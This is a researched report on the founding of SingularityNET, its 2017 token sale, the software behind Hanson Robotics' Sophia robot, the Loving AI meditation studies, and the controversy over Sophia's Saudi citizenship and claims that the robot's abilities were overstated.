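# SingularityNET, Hanson Robotics and the Sophia robot

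## How Goertzel and Hanson came to found SingularityNET, 2007 to December 2017

SingularityNET runs an online marketplace where customers pay for artificial intelligence (AI) services in the project's own cryptocurrency. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the robot designer David Hanson and the blockchain entrepreneur Simone Giacomelli founded it in 2017. Hanson already had a company, Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong, which builds and owns Sophia, a humanoid robot with a mobile, lifelike face. Goertzel was the company's chief scientist. In autumn 2017, when Saudi Arabia declared Sophia a citizen, the founders used the robot on stage and on video to promote SingularityNET.

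Almost all AI at the time was narrow AI, software for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. Goertzel's declared aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have the breadth of human intelligence. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies, so that no single company controls it; bitcoin runs on one. Some blockchains also hold smart contracts, small programs that carry out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment once the seller has delivered. In a token sale, also called an initial coin offering, a project raises money by selling the public a new cryptocurrency, often before there is much to spend it on. SingularityNET named its cryptocurrency the AGI token after the goal, though the token is only a means of payment and voting.

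### A sculptor and a mathematician in Hong Kong

Hanson came to robotics from art. He studied film, animation and video at the Rhode Island School of Design, and ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists him as a sculptor and technical consultant at Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks. He then earned a doctorate in interactive arts and engineering, and in 2007 he founded Hanson Robotics in Dallas. In an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization, he said he had begun making humanoid robots "as a new artistic medium" (Jewell, 2018). By the time of the interview, the company employed around 50 people and made its money mainly from renting, leasing and maintaining robots.

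Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics and led the development of OpenCog, an open-source software architecture that he meant as a route to AGI. In *Sophia is not AGI*, a 2020 AI Podcast interview, he said he first met Hanson in "maybe 2007 or something", at a futurist conference where both were speaking. Both loved the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick and wanted to build machines that would be good to people, but they disagreed about how. Goertzel was looking for an abstract algorithm that would let a system absorb human values, while Hanson thought the machine should look people in the eye, win their affection and learn to return it.

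Goertzel moved to Hong Kong in 2011. By his own account, he invited Hanson to give a talk at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and introduced him to investors there, whose money let Hanson move Hanson Robotics to Hong Kong in 2013. According to a note by Goertzel reproduced on LittleSis, a database of ties between people and organisations, a public innovation fund in Hong Kong paid six programmers in 2013 and 2014 to work on OpenCog, with the aim of making toy robots that could learn, talk and bond with their owners. The university led the project, and Hanson Robotics took part along with two of Goertzel's firms, Novamente and Practical Visionaries.

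Goertzel did not join Hanson's company at once because he was busy with AGI research and with software for predicting stock and futures prices. But the two men saw a lot of each other, and Goertzel began to think about how to make the robots smarter. He went on to serve as chief scientist and head of software for what he calls a few years. Hanson's team switched Sophia on in February 2016 and showed it in public a month later, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. Goertzel saw the robot as a way to put AI in front of a very large audience. He also reasoned that if early AGI systems worked as nurses, tutors and home helpers, they would pick up human values by practising kindness, much as children do.

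### From mind-cloud to marketplace

SingularityNET began as a plan for robots to draw some of their intelligence from shared software in data centres, so that whatever one robot learned would become available to the others. Hanson Robotics had already built a version of this for its own robots. In September 2017, Lee's *This company wants to grow AI by using blockchain* quoted Goertzel on the company's "cloud-based infrastructure for robot intelligence", which he wanted to develop further. Novamente contributed to both stages; its chief executive disclosed in ETCentric's *SingularityNET* that the firm had worked on the "MindCloud architecture" and on SingularityNET.

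Giacomelli, the founder of a blockchain software consultancy called Vulpem, brought blockchain into the plan when he visited Hanson Robotics in May 2017. *The DAO of Sophia*, a 2021 essay by Hanson, Goertzel and Lake, dates the first clear formulation of SingularityNET to that visit. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body that token holders govern through blockchain software, and the essay proposes one for the robot.) Giacomelli and Goertzel worked out how existing blockchain technology could serve what the essay calls Goertzel and Hanson's "robotic mind-cloud", a distributed intelligence for a vast population of humanoid robots. In the podcast, Goertzel likewise says that he and Hanson had talked for quite a while about one worldwide mind, with many copies of Sophia among its user interfaces, before they founded anything.

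The public pitch was broader, with robots as one kind of customer among many. Barclay, in *Hong Kong scientist behind Sophia the robot sets sights on artificial intelligence*, gave the example of a toymaker whose walking toy bear needs to steer around obstacles. Developing the software alone would be costly, so the toymaker buys it through SingularityNET from someone who has already written it. Goertzel called this "a decentralised app store for AI".

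A robot could itself pay to use an obstacle-recognising program that an outside developer has listed in SingularityNET's registry, a smart contract that records which services are on offer. The robot's software searches the registry, chooses the program and locks some AGI tokens in escrow, another smart contract that holds the money for a set time. It sends its camera images to the program, which may be running on a computer anywhere. The program returns an answer, and the developer claims the tokens. The customer can then rate the service, which affects the developer's standing on the network. Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, a later summary of the project's white paper and platform, describes these parts and mentions robots that pay for cloud services themselves. It adds that the registry sat on the Ethereum blockchain, but SingularityNET was using a centralised version because querying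 Ethereum was slow and expensive.

Sellers could also be buyers, and Goertzel's larger hope depended on this. Ingham reported his examples in *Hanson Robotics*: the Go-playing program AlphaGo might consult a geometry AI, and a self-driving car might look up an obstacle it had never encountered. Goertzel argued that connecting all the world's narrow AIs in this way would move the whole network towards general intelligence.

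That argument has an obvious gap. A geometry program is useful only to a system that can recognize a geometry problem, and much of what narrow AI lacks is the ability to identify what help it needs. Goertzel partly conceded this in Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, where he said that the platform "doesn't eliminate the need for fundamental algorithmic work" on reasoning, learning and memory, but would give such work a place to have a rapid effect. On that reading, SingularityNET was a distribution system for AGI research that still had to succeed.

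### One set of people, two organisations

By late 2017 the overlap at the top looked like this:

| | Hanson Robotics | SingularityNET |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | Chief scientist | Co-founder, chief executive and chief scientist |
| David Hanson | Founder and chief executive | Co-founder |
| Simone Giacomelli | – | Co-founder |
| Sophia (the robot) | "Chief Humanoid" | "Chief Humanoid" |

Goertzel recalled in 2020 that he "stepped back" from Hanson Robotics when he got deeply into blockchain. But he held both jobs throughout the fundraising, and Hanson still called him the company's chief scientist when speaking to Jewell in September 2018.

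Some of the press mistook the overlap for ownership. finews.asia's *Swiss Firm Breaks Crypto Record* called SingularityNET a spin-off of Hanson Robotics, and Ingham treated it as a Hanson Robotics project. Goertzel had invited this mistake in the September interview that Lee reported, when he spoke for Hanson Robotics and said "we've launched a new project called SingularityNET".

The term "spin-off" fairly describes where the idea for SingularityNET developed, but it misdescribes the ownership. A company that spins off a business usually keeps shares in it or gives them to its own shareholders. Barclay described SingularityNET as a Swiss non-profit, and a foundation has no shares. Hanson Robotics was also only one of the SingularityNET Foundation's four founders, according to Built on Cardano. The others were the OpenCog Foundation, Novamente and Vulpem. Goertzel was probably the main link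 between the four, having founded or helped to run three of them.

### Sophia in the sales campaign

Goertzel and Hanson spent the autumn attending conferences with Sophia. Their 2021 essay calls the robot "one of the key members of the founding SingularityNET team". Goertzel showed Sophia at the Ethereal Summit, a blockchain event in San Francisco, to demonstrate what AI could do and how it might benefit from a blockchain.

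The most elaborate show took place in November at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Goertzel presented SingularityNET there through a staged debate between Sophia and Professor Einstein, another Hanson Robotics robot. Ingham reports that Sophia delivered much of the pitch. Its lines described the network as an open market that anyone could join, and said it would supply AI modules "that my robot mind can draw on". Goertzel told the audience that the project was an idea "some of us humans and robots got to come up with".

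The caption of a photograph from the opening day, later used by Human Rights Watch, calls Sophia the Chief Humanoid of both Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET. Journalists named only one of the two. Motley (2017), in *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform*, called the robot Chief Humanoid at SingularityNET, while Inverse's *Sophia the Robot is Crowdfunding AI 'Global Brain' to Make Herself Smarter* called it Hanson Robotics' "Chief Humanoid Officer". The two articles also differ on how the token sale was announced. Motley wrote that Sophia announced it in Lisbon, while Inverse reported an announcement in the last week of November, with a promotional video presented by Sophia. The founders most likely unveiled the project in Lisbon and gave the terms of the sale three weeks later.

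When asked, Marcello Mari of SingularityNET told VentureBeat that Sophia was "not able to write a pitch or even conceive the problem", and that an AI able to decide what was best for its own brain might be 15 years off. His statement contradicted what Goertzel had said on stage about humans and robots. Inverse's headline presented the robot as raising money to make itself smarter, as did Futurism's *The World’s First Robot Citizen Needs Your Help to Become Smarter* (2017).

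According to Futurism, SingularityNET's white paper (the document in which a token project sets out its plans for buyers) named Sophia as one of the first SingularityNET Agents, programs that trade on the network. Other developers would be able to use Sophia's "cognitive services", and Sophia would benefit from the intelligence of other agents. Bitcoin Magazine, which had seen parts of a draft, reported that robots like Sophia would carry SingularityNET nodes. Neither article names a service that Sophia would sell. Lopes and Alexandre (2018), in *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the project's authors liked to cite Sophia as both a test of the idea and a client for it.

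### The token sale

SingularityNET offered 500 million AGI tokens for a total of $36 million, or 7.2 cents each. Part was for private investors and the rest for the public. The sale was to open on 8 December 2017. Buyers first had to register on a "whitelist" and enter the amount they wished to contribute. When nearly 10,000 people had entered a total of more than $150 million, SingularityNET moved the opening to the second half of the month.

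SingularityNET's press release of 22 December, which FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017) printed in full, put the final demand at $361 million, ten times the cap, from more than 20,000 registrants. That total counts what registrants said they intended to spend, and checks on identity and money laundering cut the pool of eligible buyers to 5,000. The release does not give the amount those 5,000 had offered, which would be a better measure of demand.

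According to the same release, all the tokens sold out less than 60 seconds after the public sale opened. SingularityNET's own email to its supporters, reproduced in the Steemit blog post *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs* ("TGE" stands for token generation event), shows that the sale took about a day. It opened on 21 December with a limit of 5 ether, Ethereum's currency, per person. Thousands of people bought tokens over the next 24 hours. On 22 December SingularityNET lifted the limit, and the remaining tokens sold in 66 seconds.

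CoinDesk's price listing, *SingularityNET v1*, also dates the token to 21 December. Invest in Blockchain's *Gone in 60 Seconds* says the sale started on 19 December, but the email was written closer to the event and is far more detailed, so 21 to 22 December is the better date. The correct time is 66 seconds, but it covers only the tokens left after a day of capped purchases and any private sales, so the claim that the sale raised "$36 million in a minute" is not quite accurate. Goertzel repeated the 60-second version in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, and credited the result to new collaborators and six months of work on publicity, fundraising, token design and legal matters.

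Nobody can say precisely how much of the money Sophia brought in. The robot got SingularityNET into general technology news, which few token projects managed. But 2017 was a boom year in which token sales raised about $3.5 billion, by finews.asia's figures, and projects without a robot, such as Filecoin ($257 million) and Tezos ($232 million), raised much more than SingularityNET. In that market, an AI project led by a well-known researcher might well have reached a $36 million cap without a humanoid robot.

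It is also unclear whether any of the money went to Hanson Robotics, the robot's owner. VentureBeat, which called the company a "founding partner", reported that 32 per cent would be spent on business development, including 5 per cent for socially beneficial projects, 26 per cent on network infrastructure, and 42 per cent on AI and internet-connected devices. This breakdown does not list Hanson Robotics separately, though "AI development" could cover work on robots. The press release, the email and the founders' 2021 essay mention no loan or shareholding between the two organisations in 2017, and no licence fee for the use of Sophia. They also do not list who received tokens outside the public sale, so Hanson or his company may have held some. The documented links are the shared founders, the earlier grant, Novamente's work on both systems and Hanson Robotics' part in setting up the foundation.

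Sophia's software was still barely connected to the network, though this was the link buyers had heard most about. In a post written after the sale, Goertzel described his work to build OpenCog more deeply into the robot's control software and said this work "doesn't involve SingularityNET extensively yet, but it will soon".

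## What software ran Sophia, and what Goertzel's team built, 2016 to 2020

Sophia ran on three control systems in these years. In scripted mode, the robot recited text written for the occasion. In chatbot mode, software matched what people said to prepared replies. In the third mode, the robot ran on OpenCog, the software with which Goertzel intended to reach AGI. Goertzel wrote in 2018 that most public appearances had used the first two. In *Sophia Robot* (2021), Thomas Riccio put the scripted share of early events at 90 per cent. Riccio, a theatre director, first wrote dialogue for Hanson's robots in 2005 and was creative director of Hanson Robotics from 2018 to early 2019.

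| | Scripted mode | Chatbot mode | OpenCog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A finished script | Speech converted to text, and faces seen by the cameras | The same, plus facts in a shared knowledge store |
| What picks the words | The writer | Keyword rules, with an occasional web search or generated sentence | Rules that depend on the system's current goals |
| What picks the expression | Tags in the script, or software that fits expressions to the text | Tags in the reply, and stock movements during pauses | Rules, with emotion recognition from 2018 |
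| What people wrote beforehand | Everything | The rules and nearly all the replies | The rules, and often the phrases too |

### A speech, a talk show and a door

For a graduation ceremony at the Rhode Island School of Design, where Hanson had studied, Riccio wrote all of Sophia's lines beforehand and rehearsed them with the school's president, Rosanne Somerson. Sophia asks when it can start as a student, and Somerson replies that there is an application process. Writers could also insert tags to trigger expressions at chosen points. Riccio gives examples from an earlier robot, Bina48, including "yawn" and "nod". Goertzel told Quartz in November 2017 that Sophia's software could also use machine learning to fit expressions and pauses to a text.

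When Sophia appeared with Jimmy Fallon on *The Tonight Show* in April 2017, the robot called the programme its favourite, told a corny joke and suggested taking over as host. Quartz thought this was probably chatbot mode. A reply in that mode takes several steps, which one of Sophia's first writers, Audrey Brown, described to Riccio:

1. The cameras detect a face. By 2019 Hanson's robots could recognise about 30 people and greet them by name.
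2. The robot sends a recording of the person's speech to Google, whose software returns a line of lower-case text without punctuation.
3. ChatScript, which Wilcox (2011), in *ChatScript User's Manual*, describes as a language for turning a user's text into a text response, looks for keywords and picks a reply.
4. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud while motors move the face.
5. If nothing matches, the robot falls back on a stock line.

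The second step, speech recognition, caused the most trouble. Brown said it favoured American English and failed on long sentences. Goertzel recalled on the AI Podcast that it could not cope with Hong Kong accents, so the robot "always sounded stupid". By 2020, neural networks were composing some of the replies. Goertzel had spent weeks having Sophia's chatbot talk to one from Facebook, and found that Sophia's repeated itself more but stayed on topic longer. He thought neither understood what it was talking about.

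Quartz gave "Is the door open or shut?" as an example of a question Sophia could answer when the team used the robot for research. Unlike a joke about hosting a talk show, the right answer can't be written in advance, because it depends on the state of the door. In OpenCog's design, vision software would put a fact about the door into the shared knowledge store, and the dialogue software would look it up.

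Sophia's public role diverted the work from questions like this. On the podcast, Goertzel said that a robot built for AGI research should be like a toddler, learning language from what it saw, but Sophia had to talk about sport, the weather or whatever conference had booked it. Goertzel also admitted that he could not always tell which of the three systems was running. He said he could tell after half an hour of conversation but not after three or four minutes, so an audience watching a short interview could not tell either.

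### The writers and the code

Riccio calls Sophia's character a palimpsest because the team reworked much of it from the dialogue and gestures of earlier Hanson robots, as writing a character from scratch took too long. Brown, a former DJ, was the main writer until 2018, when the company hired several women to keep up with bookings. For a corporate event, one or two writers worked with the sponsor, and Jeanne Lim, the marketing chief and later chief executive, approved the text. The writers reused scripts from event to event, changing the names and the sales pitch. According to Riccio, the team aimed both to develop Sophia as a compassionate character and to write enough event scripts to keep money coming in, and these aims often clashed.

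The writers also planned for breakdowns. Sophia's backstory made the robot young and "still learning", so a long pause or an irrelevant answer could pass for innocence. While the software searched for a reply, head and face movements kept up what Riccio calls "an illusion of thinking and feeling". Riccio asks, "Am I complicit in the ruse?", and answers that Sophia is a work of art, which people should not judge by the standards of advanced AI. That defence covers only the science-fiction character, but Hanson Robotics' page about the robot, *Sophia*, also presents it as a platform for AI research.

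Hanson Robotics had posted some of Sophia's code on GitHub, where outsiders could read it. Quartz reported in 2017 that experts who had done so agreed that Sophia was best described as "a chatbot with a face". Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, thought Sophia's main contribution was getting many human-like components to work together, though others had done each part better. Disney's mechanical Abraham Lincoln, for example, had less jarring facial expressions but could not converse.

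Goertzel's account is much the same. He compared the software to a "walking skeleton", an engineer's term for a system that starts with a crude version of every part, which the builders then improve one by one. "There's a lot of AI in there," he said on the podcast. "There's not any AGI in there." The reviewers' verdict has two limits. Riccio notes that the company kept the written content private, so the reviewers could not have learned from the published code how much of the talk was prepared. They also read the code before OpenCog became a usable controller for the robot.

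### What OpenCog added

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network whose nodes and links are called Atoms. An Atom can stand for a word, a concept or a relation between two other Atoms. Iklé, Goertzel and colleagues explain in *Using Tononi Phi to Measure Consciousness of a Cognitive System* (2018) that different kinds of programs, such as those for logic and language analysis, all work on this store. Because the store is large, each Atom has a score for its short-term importance. The Atoms that matter most to the system's current goals make up its "attentional focus".

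One of those programs, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), reasons from uncertain premises, estimating how likely a conclusion is. In 2016 Goertzel's team used it to have Han, another Hanson robot, carry out simple syllogisms (if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C). Goertzel later called the logic trivial and the demonstration mostly an exercise in connecting the systems. The same year, Sophia used OpenCog to hold a conversation at an AGI conference, relying largely on statistical language models that the team had trained on Philip K. Dick's novels.

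GHOST, OpenCog's dialogue engine, mattered more to Sophia. Like ChatScript, it runs on rules that people write. But it works inside OpenCog, so its rules can also respond to what the cameras detect, and it controls the face as well as the voice. OpenPsi, another component, helps decide what the robot does next. It assigns each goal an urgency and has rules for which action serves which goal in which situation. If the most urgent goal is to start a breathing exercise and the person has just agreed to try one, OpenPsi favours the phrase and expression that begin it.

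Goertzel wrote in 2018 that, after years of effort, OpenCog had become stable enough to control Sophia in real time only in the previous few months. So in 2016 and 2017, when the robot became famous, OpenCog was a laboratory system that the team used in occasional demonstrations.

### Sophia as meditation guide

The most substantial research with Sophia was Loving AI, a project in which the robot led people through meditation and relaxation exercises. Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation ran it with the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organisation that studies consciousness. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first ten participants, who each spent 10 to 15 minutes with the robot in Hong Kong in September 2017. They wore heart monitors and filled in questionnaires about love, mood and resilience before and after the session. On average,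 they reported more loving feelings and a better mood, and their heart rates fell. The study had no matched control group, and the team called the results "preliminary and inconclusive".

A person's heart rate may well fall when they sit quietly for 15 minutes, with or without a robot. The night before the last three sessions, the team also changed the treatment by programming Sophia to copy people's blinks. During one of those sessions, a fault left the robot silent for eight minutes. It sat with its eyes closed, copying the participant, who later described a transcendent experience. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that the experience might have been less profound if Sophia had not "malfunctioned". It is hard to credit the AI with the pilot's most striking session if it produced no words for much of it.

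Sophia was almost certainly in chatbot mode during the pilot, though accounts of the software differ. Goertzel and colleagues credited both ChatScript and OpenCog in 2017, but a year later Goertzel wrote that the pilot had used a fairly simple chatbot script. *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, a 2018 workshop paper by Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, also names ChatScript as the system that controlled Sophia's replies and expressions.

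That paper gives results for 26 people in the Hong Kong experiment, probably including the first ten, and for 35 more at Sofia University in California in June 2018. For the second experiment the team switched to OpenCog, using OpenPsi and GHOST. A neural network now classified each person's expression as one of seven emotional states, and the robot copied the expression about two seconds later. In validation, the network's labels were correct 63 per cent of the time. Some participants talked to Sophia, some to an animated face on a laptop, and some to a voice from a laptop with a blank screen.

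| | Hong Kong, 2017 | California, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 35, in three groups |
| Length of session | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Control software | ChatScript | OpenCog |
| Loving feelings | Rose (p < 0.002) | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | Rose (p < 0.02) | Rose (p < 0.008) |
| Pleasant mood | Rose (p < 0.005) | No significant change |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the sessions made no difference.)

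People who saw the robot's face or the animated one tended to report a larger change than those who only heard the voice. Mossbridge and colleagues concluded that the technology, not the participants' wish to please, produced the effect, but their evidence is too weak to support that. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the team tested each group separately instead of testing the differences between groups. No comparison group meditated with a human teacher or sat alone. The animated face did nearly as well as Sophia, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the effect needs a robot.

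Hanson Robotics' *The Making of Sophia*, a blog post about the follow-up research, reports that participants were happier after interacting with the robot. In Mossbridge and colleagues' figures for California, the rise in pleasant mood was not statistically significant.

The experiments cannot show whether OpenCog made Sophia a better guide than ChatScript had, because the team changed the software, the place, the length of the session and the emotion detection all at once. Much of the dialogue probably stayed the same, since OpenCog's *loving-ai-ghost* (2018), a code repository from the month before the California sessions, is a conversion of the project's ChatScript rules to GHOST. Goertzel conceded that this was not a very sophisticated use of OpenCog, though it let the team combine perception, movement and speech more flexibly.

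### A number for consciousness

Goertzel's team also used OpenCog to calculate phi, a number that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a measure of how conscious a system is. In Tononi's theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it holds information as a whole that its parts do not hold separately. Phi is the amount of information lost when the system is divided into parts in the way that loses the least. The computation needed grows so fast with the number of parts that researchers have to approximate phi. Iklé and colleagues cite a count of at least 420 ways to define the calculation.

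Publicity was part of the motivation. In an email to Iklé that May, Goertzel (2017) wrote that phi had some acceptance as a measure of consciousness and that linking it to OpenCog would allow "a wizzy and popular paper". The team recorded changes in the importance scores in OpenCog's attentional focus and used them to estimate phi. In the first experiment, OpenCog read articles about insects and then about poisons. Phi jumped when the concept "insecticide" first became important. In the second, Sophia led part of a meditation session under the control of GHOST. Thousands of Atoms passed through the attentional focus, so the team condensed their scores into three series of numbers before estimating phi. Phi was higher while Sophia and the participant were talking and lower while the robot watched the participant meditate.

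Iklé and colleagues called this a qualitative and preliminary match between phi and the system's behaviour. They treated phi as a measure of how far a system integrates information, and some of them thought it captured just one aspect of consciousness. Even the modest reading is uncertain, because OpenCog has more to process during a conversation than during a silence, and phi may simply have tracked that. Calculating phi for an ordinary chatbot in the same session would have helped to test this, but they did not make that comparison. Hanson Robotics nevertheless said on its web page that its Hanson AI framework "generates the Tononi Phi signals of consciousness". *Sentience Quest* (Hanson, Varcoe and colleagues, 2025) also cites the study as a promising result but attributes it to the company's Philip K. Dick robot, though the experiment used Sophia.

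### Arms for Sophia

By 2020 the company was also working on Sophia's hands. *A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (Hanson, Imran and colleagues, 2020) describes a pair of arms with 28 independently moving joints and pressure sensors in the fingertips. An early version could deal six cards for the casino game baccarat in an average of 25 seconds, drawing and placing them with 99.5 per cent accuracy. It did this using conventional motion control, which calculates the joint angles that bring a hand to a chosen point.

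To grasp unfamiliar objects, which is harder, the team used a neural network that takes an image with depth information and estimates, for every pixel, how well a grip centred there would work. They trained it on 885 images of real objects and reported success rates of 87 per cent on previously unseen objects and 92 per cent on household objects that moved during the attempt. But they listed trying the network on the robotic arm, and then on Sophia, among their next steps, so these rates do not show how well Sophia could pick things up. The team also had yet to implement the "neuro-symbolic" part of the title, which would combine the network with logical reasoning about objects.

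### Did the marketplace ever supply Sophia?

Token buyers had heard that Sophia would use AI services from SingularityNET's marketplace and sell its own services there. According to a photographer's project text on LensCulture, Sophia's new mind would be a "core node" of the network. In 2018, Goertzel expected to bring SingularityNET's AI agents into the robot over the following year.

The two organisations worked together. Goertzel and three other contributors to the phi study gave both SingularityNET and Hanson Robotics as their employers, and Mossbridge and colleagues' funding note includes SingularityNET. But the shared team appears to have installed its software in Sophia without using the marketplace. GHOST was running Sophia by June 2018. Eight months later, the second version of SingularityNET's white paper (SingularityNET, 2019) still listed GHOST among the services "under development"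 for the network, along with face recognition, gaze tracking and emotion recognition.

Later descriptions are no more specific. The Next Web's *When you wish upon an algorithm* reported in November 2018 that SingularityNET was still "developing" a way to power Hanson's robots with AI from the cloud. On the podcast in 2020, Goertzel said the shared cloud mind for Sophia "had been" part of the goal. In February 2021 Alishba Imran, one of the arm controller's designers, mentioned a collaboration with SingularityNET in a post on the Sophia 2020 platform. A 2023 speaker's biography at Rhodes House in Oxford lists SingularityNET among Sophia's research partners. None of these accounts describes the robot finding a service in the registry and paying for it in AGI tokens. There may have been an unpublished trial, but no documented version of Sophia's software regularly used services from the marketplace.

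Sophia did depend on cloud AI for one basic task, speech recognition. The robot used Google's service in the chatbot that Brown described, in both Loving AI experiments and on the 2020 platform.

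## Saudi citizenship and the charge that Sophia misled the public, October 2017 to 2019

Saudi Arabia declared Sophia a citizen on 25 October 2017, when the robot still spoke mostly from scripts and prepared replies. The award made Sophia far better known and intensified an old complaint among AI researchers that Hanson and Goertzel were letting people believe the robot was more capable than it was.

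### Riyadh, 25 October 2017

Sophia appeared on a panel about robotics and AI at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh where Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund courted foreign investors. Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC moderated the panel. The day before, the government had announced Neom, a $500 billion business zone in which robots were to feature heavily.

According to the Business Wire press release *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017), Sorkin told the robot, "you have been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot". Sophia thanked the kingdom, claimed to be "very honored and proud", and called the moment historic.

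Hanson was not there, and he said in a later interview, TahawulTech's *David Hanson*, that he had never visited Saudi Arabia. "They surprised us," he said. He said he saw the news the next day and that his chief marketing officer was surprised too. In Buddhistdoor's *The Potential of Personhood*, he said the government had neither asked the company nor notified it.

Someone must have supplied the robot's thank-you, because a keyword chatbot was unlikely to have a line ready about being the first robot citizen, and the company normally scripted and rehearsed what Sophia said at conferences. The most likely explanation is that the organisers told whoever was operating the robot shortly before the panel, and that the news did not reach Hanson. His surprise would then have been genuine, though the company's people in Riyadh would have known.

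### What Saudi Arabia granted

*Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot* (Korosec, 2017) reported that the kingdom had given a robot "the same status reserved for humans", but the official statements support much less. The press release cites no decree and lists no rights or duties. The culture and information ministry confirmed the award but did not answer when DW asked what benefits came with it (DW, *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship*, 2017).

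Saud Qahtani, an adviser to the royal court, tweeted that Sophia was receiving Saudi nationality and a passport as a "symbolic gesture" to present Neom, according to a summary by WEE Portal (2017). The Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat also described the award as symbolic in *Saudi Arabia Grants First Ever Citizenship to a Robot*.

In mid-November, Quartz reported that Hanson Robotics was still waiting for formal documents and a discussion of what citizenship meant for a robot. Riccio writes that the Saudis never defined the citizenship and that it has no legal status. So the documented grant consists of an announcement and an adviser's tweet. None of these accounts cites a decree, names a specific right or describes an actual passport.

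Several critics call the citizenship "honorary", which fairly describes the result. But the government's release used the plain word "citizen", and later accounts often took it literally. Buddhistdoor calls it "a real citizenship", and some reference works state as fact that Sophia received legal personhood.

It was also unclear which robot held the citizenship. A company spokesperson told Quartz that Sophia was a "holistic entity and concept", so an identical second robot would not have a separate identity. Riccio said that four or five Sophias, each slightly different, were touring at once before the Covid-19 pandemic. Goertzel nevertheless named uniqueness as one of the qualities that might give Sophia a better claim to rights than Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

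### Women, migrant workers and a citizen for sale

Saudi social media users quickly compared Sophia with Saudi women. DW noted that the robot had appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian, while the law required women to have a guardian and had only just changed to let them drive. If the citizenship carried no rights, then strictly speaking Sophia had no more rights than a Saudi woman. The comparison with migrant workers is harder to answer, because Saudi Arabia rarely naturalises foreigners, including the labourers who do much of the country's work under poor conditions, yet it gave Sophia the title of citizen to advertise a building project.

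Goertzel defended Saudi Arabia in *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI*, an article by James Vincent published in The Verge on 10 November 2017. He said that rights for a robot seemed to go together with more human rights in general there, not fewer, and pointed to the decision to let women drive. But that decision came a month before Sophia received citizenship, and events in one country during one autumn are weak evidence of a correlation.

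Riccio writes that Sophia's female writers also objected strongly and lobbied Hanson Robotics to return the citizenship. The company kept it, which Riccio attributes to the hope of future investment, since Neom promised a large market for robots and Hanson Robotics constantly needed money. The writers instead gave Sophia's chatbot more to say about women's rights and social justice, though Riccio concedes that this had little real-world effect. Writing about the citizenship in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), the law scholar Ryan Calo advised readers to "note the ugly irony and move on".

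Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Bath, objected to what the award implied about citizenship. "It's obviously bullshit," she told James Vincent for The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017). She asked how it would affect people to think "you can have a citizen that you can buy", an equal they could switch off. She also argued that companies could use artificial persons to avoid legal responsibility. If a robot is liable for the damage it does or the tax on what it earns, its owner may not be.

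The announcement in Riyadh did not create that danger, because it made nobody liable for anything. But the European Parliament was considering a status of "electronic person" for robots at the time, and the British Council reports that 150 experts wrote to the European Commission in 2018 to oppose the idea. Goertzel himself gave Vincent a good illustration of Bryson's point when he imagined someone 3D-printing robots with voting rights to swing an election. By Riccio's figures, each Sophia cost upwards of $200,000 to build.

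Hanson answered such objections by comparing Sophia to a baby. He told TahawulTech that people give infants rights even though infants lack adult intelligence, so perhaps "we should start affording her respect and rights". The analogy is weak because a baby grows into an adult, while Sophia would become intelligent only if engineers replaced its software with something they had not yet invented.

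Kriti Sharma, vice-president of AI at the software company Sage, was more concerned with what audiences would learn than with law, and Sharma's objection did not depend on Sophia's citizenship. In Sharma and Cianciolo's *We’re All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot* (2017), published two days after the ceremony, Sharma wrote that putting AI on a human platform gives the public "a false sense of what AI actually is". Most AI has no body, gender or personality. Sharma thought that talk of humanlike robots frightened people away from useful software and distracted them from real problems, such as bias in the data.

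### LeCun and the hurt robot

The quarrel with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, began with a Business Insider interview with Sophia in December 2017. Business Insider had also interviewed the robot in Lisbon a month earlier. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, Edwards reported asking it how it learned things and getting a question about "the Bitcoin bubble" in reply. Goertzel, who was looking after the robot that day, agreed that it did not seem to know how it learned. Edwards still called Sophia a promising start and expected its answers to improve quickly.

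LeCun shared the December interview on Twitter and wrote that Sophia was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic". He suggested the names "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and told Business Insider's technology channel that it was "complicit in this scam". Ghosh quotes the comment at length in *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*.

Later in January, a reply on Sophia's Twitter account described the robot as "a bit hurt" and still learning, and added, "I do not pretend to be who I am not." LeCun answered on Facebook on 17 January. In The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot*, published the next day, Vincent quotes him blaming "the (human) puppeteers behind Sophia". LeCun wrote of the robot, "It has no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says." He thought the public's comments would be funny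 if they did not show how many people were being deceived.

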